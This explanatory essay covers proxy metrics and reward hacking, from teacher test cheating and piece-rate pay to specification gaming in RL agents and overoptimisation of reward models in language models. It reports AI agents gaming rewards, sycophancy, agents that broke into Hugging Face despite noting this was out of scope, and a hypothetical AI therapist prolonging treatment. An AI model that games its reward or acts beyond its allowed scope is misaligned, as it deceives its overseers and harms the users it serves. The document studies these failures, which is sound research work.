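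In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of the test result. Teachers like some of the work for its own sake, so they will teach some thinking skills without a bonus. They add hours on basic skills until the bonus for another hour would no longer make up for the extra effort, but they stop adding hours on thinking skills once another hour would not be worth it for its own sake.

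The two tasks compete if an hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus, α, for this case:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of one more hour on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher spends more hours on it, and C₁₂ measures how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of the other. σ² measures the noise in the test, and r measures how much the teacher dislikes risk.

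The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each extra hour on basic skills. If the test is perfectly reliable, σ² is zero and the bottom of the fraction is 1. The best bonus is then the value of an hour on basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills it displaces.

In a hypothetical example, an hour spent on basic skills is worth $30 to the school and an hour on thinking skills is worth $40.

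| Hours of thinking skills lost per extra hour on basic skills | Best bonus per hour on basic skills |
|---|---|
| −0.25 (the tasks help each other) | $40 |
| 0 | $30 |
| 0.25 | $20 |
| 0.5 | $10 |
| 0.75 | $0 |

A school that overlooks the competition between tasks will pay too much. In the row where each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills, if the school pays the full $30 and the teacher adds four hours a week on basic skills, two hours of thinking skills are lost. The school gains $120 from the added hours and loses $80 from the missing ones. The extra effort also costs the teacher $60 (the first added minutes cost almost nothing, the last ones $30 an hour), so together they are $20 worse off than with no bonus. A $10 bonus would have left them almost $7 better off. A noisy test would lower the best bonus further, because the school has to compensate a cautious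 teacher for pay that depends partly on luck.

Above 0.75, any bonus does harm even before we count the teacher's effort. At 0.9, each extra hour on basic skills adds $30 of basic skills and destroys $36 of thinking skills, so test scores rise while the teaching gets worse. This is reward hacking, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat. The formula gives a negative bonus here, but teachers could easily collect it by lowering their pupils' scores, so the school does best to pay a flat salary, even though it has a perfect test.

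Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward a builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial construction contracts often include such rewards. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but a homeowner cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If these all compete with speed for the builder's attention, a bonus for speed could lead the builder to neglect them entirely. A builder paid a fixed price is at least willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

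Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the flat salary. Salaried teachers still teach, but a system that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. A constant reward is therefore useless for training, even though it is one of the few proxies that are unhackable under the theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

Employers can also divide tasks between workers by how easily the results can be measured. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. They suggest that similar reasoning explains why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage.

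### Teachers who changed the answers

Teachers can also cheat, rather than just move effort from one kind of teaching to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools. Their data covered more than 40,000 classes and included every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating.

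One sign of cheating was an unusually large rise in a class's scores followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils keep at least part of what a good teacher taught them, but they learn nothing when somebody changes the answers on their sheets. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers in the middle of the test, or a class missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

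Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they occurred together. The two were almost unrelated among classes with ordinary answer patterns, but the share of classes with strange score changes rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. They used the excess over the ordinary relationship to estimate that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year.

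The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering real answer sheets, it detected fewer than 60% of the classes in which they had corrected six answers for half the pupils. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes that had made the same gain honestly.

In 2002 the school district let them test the method on current classes. A few weeks after the regular test, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows the gains in reading since the previous year. The district's average gain on the regular test was 14.3 points.

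| Classes | Gain on the regular test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the retest, the suspected cheats lost more than half of their gain, while the teachers the method had classified as good kept all of theirs. This is much stronger evidence than the statistical estimate alone, because Jacob and Levitt made their predictions beforehand.

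Cheating also increased when the incentives to cheat grew stronger. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils who failed the test. In weak classes (one standard deviation below the average), the two policies raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above the average, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. These increases are large given the mild pressure on teachers. During those years the district never carried out its threat to close and restaff an elementary school on probation, and holding pupils back had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

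Smaller details fit the same explanation. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have to falsify two different tests. It was more common in classes where more of the pupils' scores counted towards the official results, and teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count.

The Chicago schools showed several kinds of gaming. Teachers who neglect untested subjects behave as the multitask model predicts. Jacob and Levitt also found many classes in which nearly every pupil ended the test with a string of the same letter, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to. The test had no penalty for guessing, so this could only help, and Jacob and Levitt did not count it as cheating. This practice is close to specification gaming. A teacher who changes a pupil's wrong answer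 to the right one is doing something closer to tampering with the reward signal, like bribing the person who counts the shots.

### Piece rates at a windshield installer

Paying for measured results can also work well. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, the company moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging $20 for each piece of glass fitted. It also guaranteed them about $11 an hour, roughly their old wage.

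Safelite introduced the scheme gradually, so Lazear could compare the same people under both kinds of pay, using monthly records for about 3,700 installers. After he adjusted for the month and year, output per worker was 36% higher under the piece rate, and a given worker's output was 20% higher. The rest of the gain came partly from changes in staff, because productive installers became more likely to stay than slow ones, and partly from the order in which the company introduced the scheme. The abstract of the published version, *performance pay productivity*, puts the overall gain at 44% and reports that profits also rose.

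The number of windshields installed is an imperfect proxy for what Safelite wants, because an installer can save time by fitting them badly. But a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company knows who fitted it. That installer had to buy new glass and replace the windshield without pay before taking on any paid work. Under another arrangement, the company assigned the unpaid repair at random to someone in the same shop, and colleagues pressed careless installers to improve or resign.

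Lazear describes these safeguards but does not report defect rates, so the evidence that they worked is indirect. If windshields had kept breaking, Safelite would presumably have wanted to return to hourly pay, and it showed no sign of wanting to. Lazear also warns against generalising from one company where output is easy to measure and faults are easy to trace.

In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi compared technicians at a large home-services firm. Those on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. Safelite's safeguards would have missed this drop in satisfaction. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect it, because a defect leads to a complaint that names the technician, while a brusque visit may go unreported.

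### Incomplete contracts

Safelite's piece rate did not account for whether workers were courteous or got mud on a customer's seats. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out situations that matter, whether because nobody thought of them, because listing them would cost too much, or because no court could verify what happened. Nearly all contracts are incomplete.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract between the designer and the system. In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and its designer has not thought about a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because going around would take longer and the reward does not depend on the vase.

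A human mover whose contract mentioned only boxes would still walk around the vase. The mover grew up among people who disapprove of breaking things, and in a dispute a court would read a duty of reasonable care into the contract. A reward function has no social norms or courts to fill its gaps unless somebody builds a substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on systems that can work out what a community would take an instruction to include.

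Language models have narrowed part of this gap since 2018. They were trained on a great deal of text about vases and movers, and can often supply the missing term when asked. But a mover who broke the vase would also expect to pay for it and would be embarrassed. A system may be able to state a norm without having any comparable reason to follow it.

### Do narrow metrics teach AI agents to cheat?

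In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames recent misconduct by AI agents on the measures companies train them with. He argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimizes for imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. The results include cheating, overconfident wrong answers and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, then went ahead.

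Acemoglu also suspects that a model that overfits to one metric may behave worse on other tasks, because companies adjust the whole model for each new task, such as coding or legal work. Acemoglu says the models are too complex to confirm this. The proposed remedies are simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains.

Safelite doesn't fit the first part of this argument well. Windshields per day is as narrow a metric as any on Acemoglu's list, but paying for it made the same workers a fifth more productive. A narrow metric seems to do the most harm when nobody checks what it leaves out, or when the people who cause faults don't bear the consequences.

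Much AI training fits that description. When user approval is the reward, the user misled by a flattering answer also grades it, and a pleased user has no reason to complain. If the advice turns out to be bad a month later, that usually doesn't change the reward the model already received. Safelite's installers would have been in the same position if drivers had rated them on the day of the installation and the company had ignored every windshield that broke afterwards. Acemoglu is therefore probably right about many of the metrics AI companies use, but the narrowness of those metrics is only part of the reason.

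This also makes it doubtful that simpler metrics would help. The share of pupils above a national norm is a simple metric, and Chicago teachers falsified it. The multitask model gives better support for confining AI models to one domain, because separating measured from unmeasured work lets an employer use strong incentives on the measured work without harming the rest. But an AI model could still cheat within its own domain.

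### When does a proxy do harm?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a more general objection to metrics, using the term "value capture" for what happens when simplified measures replace complex values. On this view, the measure does harm by distorting what people care about. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that being a proxy is enough to explain it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and people often need one because they cannot measure what they care about. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes outcomes worse.

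Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the things that matter. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those things could raise the proxy instead. Whether this makes things worse overall depends on how much the neglected things matter and how low they can fall.

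In Neth's example, the world contains amounts x of happiness and y of beauty, neither of which can be negative, and its true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it slightly from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

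Neth proposes a condition for harm that fits these two cases. Maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if the proxy neglects some good that begins above its minimum, and no other improvements could make up for that good falling to its minimum. This seems plausible for a university department that counts publications. The department could accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing all significance.

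The same example helps explain Safelite. Suppose a rule keeps beauty from falling below 3. Maximising happiness now gives 3.58 of happiness and 3 of beauty, a total of 6.58, which is better than the starting value of 6 and close to the best possible. The proxy is unchanged, but the rule limits how far beauty, which the proxy leaves out, can fall. Unpaid repairs limited the fall in quality at Safelite in the same way.

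Neth's suggestions include replacing the proxy or stopping once things get worse, but both require someone to notice the problem in time. The results also describe the long run, after the proxy has reached its maximum, and do not show how soon the harm begins. Nor do they fully answer Nguyen, because a department might stop pushing for publications well before its research suffered and still have members who had come to care about publications for their own sake.

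### The four questions

The teachers and installers knew the intended goal. Chicago's teachers knew that changing a student's answers did not mean the student had learned more, and most classes showed no sign of cheating even after the pressure increased. The teachers who cheated did so for the reward, since they tended to alter the answer sheets that counted. Individual installers at Safelite also worked faster when they were paid for speed, but part of the company's gain came from who stayed and who left, much as the youth academy in the first section produced shooters by selection.

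The strength of the incentive does not predict the harm very well. In Chicago, a threat that the district never carried out increased cheating, while Safelite tied most of its installers' earnings to the number of installations and apparently kept its quality. When the rules changed, people responded within months or a few years, and the false gains in Chicago disappeared as soon as teachers could no longer touch the tests. The district then used those results to discipline several teachers, principals and other staff.

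Discipline and unpaid repairs work on people who already have something to lose. Installers wanted money, free evenings and their colleagues' respect before Safelite introduced a piece rate, and teachers had careers and a professional conscience before 1996. An employer can use a crude bonus scheme and rely on these motives for much of the rest. The designer of a system that learns only from its reward cannot rely on them, so the reward must include any penalty for careless work. Language models fall in between, because they learn a great deal about human norms before anyone rewards them for a task, but it is much less clear what they have to lose.

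## Simulated soccer players and a racing boat that collected points

Simulated soccer shows what a faulty reward does to a system that learns from nothing else.

### The player that stayed beside the ball

The classic case appears in a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who credit it to David Andre and Astro Teller. The designers rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, presumably because a team needs the ball to score. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such cases by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, describes a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball as fast as possible.

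The evidence for this story is second-hand. Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes their team for the 1998 RoboCup, a tournament for soccer-playing programs, but doesn't mention such an agent. The list's one-sentence entry gives no reward sizes or training times, so any calculation has to use invented numbers.

Suppose a goal earns 1, each touch earns 0.1, and the agent can touch the ball at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless touching is worth

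0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10,

as much as ten immediate goals. To do as well by scoring alone, the agent would need a goal at least every nine steps, and in a typical simulator nine steps last about a second.

The obvious fix is a smaller bonus. At 0.01 per touch, endless touching is worth 1, the same as an immediate goal, but a goal 100 steps away is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If play stops after the attack, the bonus must be below 0.0037 per touch for the attack to be worth more than endless touching. For a beginner that scores from one attack in ten, the bonus must be below 0.00037, and the beginner may no longer learn much from a bonus that small. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this kind of balancing as possible but tricky in practice.

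Andre and Teller's published design ranked the rewards instead. Their players earned small scores for getting near the ball, kicking it and keeping it in the other team's half, and much larger ones for scoring and winning. Andre and Teller scaled these scores like the digits of a decimal number, meaning each to outweigh all the lesser ones together. The kicking score also required the ball to roll out of kicking range, and a player that stood next to the ball without kicking it did worse. A vibrating player would have gained little under these rules. The small scores were also capped for each match, whereas the rewards for touches in the example add up as long as play continues.

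### Shaping rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a more general solution. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which reflects how promising the situation looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) proves that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The ranking of all other policies also stays the same, because the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount.

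The extra rewards have this property because they cancel around any loop. Without discounting, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A collects

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

A hiker who returns to the starting point has likewise climbed as far as they descended. With discounting, the extra rewards over the first n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

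To rework the example, let the potential be 0.1 when the agent is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Reaching the ball now earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099. Moving away one step later brings a penalty of 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099, so the touch earns nothing overall. If the agent stays in contact instead, it loses 0.001 per step, and over an endless spell these discounted penalties also add up to 0.099. A goal 100 steps away still adds 0.37, so scoring is now better than vibrating, and a beginner still gets a prompt reward for finding the ball.

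Klassen describes a similar loop, in which a bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle scores more the longer it delays reaching the goal. If each move back also loses an extra 3 points, the pair of moves loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

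This happened in a real experiment in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Both *Specification Gaming Examples* and Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal instead. Details of the soccer robot story may also have changed in retelling.

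In the terms of the first section, adding a potential-based reward produces a proxy equivalent to the original reward, so switching policies can't raise the proxy reward while lowering the original. The guarantee is weaker in games with several learners, where the extra rewards preserve the Nash equilibria, meaning the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In matches that end, the potential must count as zero at the final whistle. Otherwise, the agent keeps whatever potential it has at that moment, which can change the ranking of policies.

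The guarantee covers only which policies are best, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the size of the ordinary rewards and on the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth.

The theorem also doesn't help when the main reward is wrong. If the coach in the first section rewards shots on target, long-range shooting is the best style because it produces 14 shots per match. Adding any potential-based reward doesn't change that, and may help the team discover the style sooner.

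### A bonus that pays once

Google's soccer simulator uses a simpler safeguard. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) describes two rewards. The first gives a team 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. The second adds a shaping reward for advancing. It divides the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from the goal and gives a bonus of 0.1 only the first time the team has the ball in each region.

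A team can collect each bonus only once per match. Without this limit, players could carry the ball back and forth across a boundary and earn 0.1 per crossing until the match ended. With it, a team can earn at most 1 per match for advancing the ball, the same as for one goal. A team that scores also receives any bonuses it has not yet collected, so it loses no bonuses by shooting from a distance.

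This bonus does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the team keeps it when the match ends. Ignoring discounting, a team that stays in its own half and draws 0–0 earns 0, the same as a team that visits all ten regions and loses 0–1. But every team that scores at least once receives the full bonus, so the total rewards of those teams differ only by goal difference.

Kurach and colleagues tested both rewards with three standard learning algorithms. The table shows the average goal difference against the simulator's built-in opponent over five training runs.

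| Algorithm and length of training | Medium opponent, goals only | Medium opponent, with bonus | Hard opponent, goals only | Hard opponent, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million steps | −0.84 | 1.11 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | −0.36 | 5.54 | −0.47 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 1.20 |

The numbers measure goals, which the designers wanted, rather than the reward with the bonus included. By that standard, rewarding territory worked, and for IMPALA it turned narrow defeats into comfortable wins. But after only 20 million steps, IMPALA did worse with the bonus than without it against all three levels of opponent.

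Researchers still use this bonus. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single attacker tries to score past defenders and a goalkeeper. Each try ends at the first goal, so the attacker can earn at most 2, with 1 for the goal and a total of 1 for the ten regions.

### Other gaps in the simulator

Agents also found loopholes unrelated to the bonus. In Google Research Football, an agent normally controls one player at a time, while a simple built-in program moves the team-mates. Kurach and colleagues experimented with an action that let the agent switch players when defending. Agents tended to use it to return control to the built-in program, so the researchers removed the action.

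*Specification Gaming Examples* includes another case, from a conference presentation of the same work. A player that was supposed to score in a one-on-one with the goalkeeper kicked the ball off the pitch instead. The goalkeeper had to take the throw-in, which left the player with a clear shot at the goal. Like Barbados, the player got the result it was supposed to get, but in a way the organisers had not intended. In the published simulator, most practice exercises end when the ball leaves the pitch, so the trick would no longer work. It is unclear whether the trick prompted that rule.

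Even goals can be a misleading measure if they all come against one opponent. Kurach and colleagues trained an agent, A, that beat the built-in opponent by 4.25 goals on average. They then trained a second agent, B, only against A. B beat A by almost 12 goals per match but managed no better than about a draw against the built-in opponent. B had learned to exploit A's weaknesses, most of which other opponents didn't share.

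### The racing boat

The best-known AI system that collected small rewards in a loop is an RL agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

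The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

The human players had the same scoring rule and could presumably reach the lagoon too, but most of them wanted to win the race.

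*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the targets a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's score. The fix depends on which description is right. If the designer added the targets to a reward for finishing, the designer could replace them with a potential based on distance along the course. But if the targets are the whole reward, circling in the lagoon scores higher than finishing, and no potential-based addition can change that.

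The main reward then has to change. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate people, who nearly always try to finish, or letting people rate its attempts. Another suggestion was to infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but that reward could also be wrong. In many racing games, driving off the road brings only a small penalty, so an agent might wrongly treat it as minor elsewhere.

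### Means and ends

The rewards for touches and targets, like the bonus for shots on target, treated a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues call such means instrumental goals, as opposed to terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. They use a small example to show that even slightly confusing the two can lead to the worst possible result.

The example translates easily into soccer. In ordinary play, a team earns 0 per step and has a small chance, ε, of winning the ball in a promising position. It loses 1 for each step in that position, because of the effort. The team can keep the ball there as long as it likes or score, which earns M and returns the team to ordinary play.

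Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A team that always goes on to score spends an average of 100 out of every 102 steps in ordinary play, one with the ball and one scoring. It earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. A team that keeps the ball forever earns −1 per step, the lowest possible rate.

Suppose the coach values possession for its own sake and gives a reward of 1 for each step with the ball, a twentieth of the reward for a goal. Under this proxy, going on to score averages (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while keeping the ball averages 1. The best policy under the coach's rule is therefore the worst policy by the true reward. Any possession bonus above about 0.2 would have the same effect.

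The same bonus can be harmless when chances are more frequent. If ε is 0.1, the scoring team completes a cycle every 12 steps and earns 21/12 = 1.75 per step under the proxy, which is more than it would get by keeping the ball. When ε falls below 1/19, scoring earns less than keeping the ball, because the team spends too much time after each goal in ordinary play, where it gets no bonus.

Marklund and colleagues state the result in terms of value. The value of a situation is the total reward above the long-run average that the best policy can expect from it. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, having the ball is worth 18.6 more than being in ordinary play, and scoring is worth 19.8 more. The two are almost equal because the best team always scores once it has the ball. A proxy that puts 7% of its weight on value and 93% on the true reward is enough to make keeping the ball the best policy. According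 to their theorem, the same happens for any fixed weight on value, however small, if goals are valuable enough and chances rare enough.

Value is still useful for training if the designer rewards changes in it. Klassen points out that a good potential function would approximate the value of each situation under the best policy. A team then gets a reward for winning the ball but nothing more for keeping it. The coach in the example mistakenly rewards the same possession at every step. *Diversity is Strength* comes close to the safer method, since it gives a reward for gaining the ball and an equal penalty for losing it.

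The theorem covers only this three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever highly rewarding situations are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. Real soccer fits only partly. Goals are infrequent, but opponents take the ball away and the match ends after 90 minutes. A coach who paid for possession would probably get a lot of cautious passing, like Tal Ben Haim's, rather than a team that never shot.

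People can also confuse means with ends when they compare examples of behaviour. People who watch two short clips of a game tend to prefer the one in which the player is closer to success, even if neither player has achieved anything yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards from such choices can learn value instead of reward. They cite an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

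Their hypothetical example of a more serious case is an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands obsessively. Human therapists start by asking a patient to wait perhaps a minute before washing, then lengthen the interval. A system that has learned to value those early successes could ask for one more minute at every session, because a cured patient stops coming and brings no further reward.

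The textbook by Sutton and Barto, which Marklund and colleagues quote, advises designers not to use rewards to tell an agent how to reach its goal. Google's results show a drawback to this advice. When rewarded only for goals, two of the three algorithms lost on average to the medium opponent, one of them after 500 million steps. A designer who needs intermediate rewards can at least make them cancel out or limit how often the agent can collect them.

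### The four questions

None of these agents represented the intended goal. The boat had a score and the ball-touching agent had a reward for touches, but neither had any concept of racing or soccer. Zabaleta, by contrast, knew why players run in a soccer match.

The rewards shaped these agents, and we can explain their behaviour without assuming that they wanted points. Whether larger models pursue the reward itself is a separate question. Training made the actions that had led to touches or targets more frequent, until the agents did little else. They resemble graduates of the youth academy more than players who have read a bonus scheme. Andre and Teller's team resembles those graduates even more closely, because an evolutionary process bred each generation from the teams that had scored best.

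Training optimized for these rewards much harder than a human team could in any season. In Google Research Football, 500 million steps amount to about 167,000 five-minute matches, or 19 months of continuous play. The algorithm's quality also matters. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small error in the reward, while a weaker one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted.

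When designers changed the rules, they also had to retrain the agents. Spanish players could adjust within a season because they knew about the new rule. A trained policy with no access to the reward function would keep circling in the lagoon after the targets had stopped giving points.

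## Language models tuned too hard on a learned score

When ordinary people play CoastRunners, higher scores may well go with better racing, but this stopped being true when training pushed the score much further. It therefore matters a great deal whether engineers train a system to maximise a score or only use the score to measure performance. Researchers have measured the effect of maximising a score most carefully in language models, where they can increase the amount of optimisation in small steps and record what happens to the true score.

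### How a language model learns from a score

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number.

Developers can use that number in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the model unchanged, has it write n answers to the same prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score.

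Either way, the answers move away from those the model would ordinarily give. The usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to where it started.

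### The gold scorer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to measure the true quality of answers at many levels of optimisation, which would have taken too many human judgements, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An answer counted as better, by definition, if the gold model scored it higher. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small model and tracked both the small model's score and the gold model's score.

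The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's gold score is 0, these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the developer keeps the best of about 147 answers, and returns to zero at about 24 million answers. The RL curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

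RL can move a model far from its starting point with much less computation than best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in RL without a KL penalty. RL also takes a larger KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between the two methods.

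Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

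However, the experiment used the gold model in place of human judges. If people prefer answers that merely look right, a reward model trained on their judgments will have a further error that this experiment could not detect.

### Later measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Their curves explain 97% to 99% of the variation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes during the first pass through the data.

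The decline isn't inevitable for every proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and an immediate decline.

One remedy is to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Under the RL formula, k rounds of this would add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. In practice, the gain may not last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates corrected a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores, but in every round the language model over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. Over-optimisation was less of a problem with a reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback.

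### Choosing the best of n players

Part of the problem arises whenever anyone selects on a noisy score. Suppose a club signs the best of n players according to a scout's score, which is the player's true ability plus an error. Ability and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in scores then comes from error, so a player's expected ability is half his score. More generally, it is the score multiplied by

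Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error)).

The signing always disappoints, but a wider search still finds a better player on average.

Now suppose that for one player in a hundred, a typing error adds a random amount between a hundred and a million points. Any player with such an error outscores every player without one, whatever his ability. A player chosen because of an error is on average no better than the rest, so the last column of the table multiplies the normal result by 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the list contains no errors.

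| Players compared | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true ability, normal errors | Winner's true ability, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The slips imitate a heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, choosing only the highest scores brings expected quality back to the average. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing as selection gets stricter.

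A KL penalty doesn't stop a model from exploiting errors in a learned score. Suppose the score overrates one in 100 million of the original model's answers by at least 10,000 points. A tuned model that gives such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.01, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two original answers.

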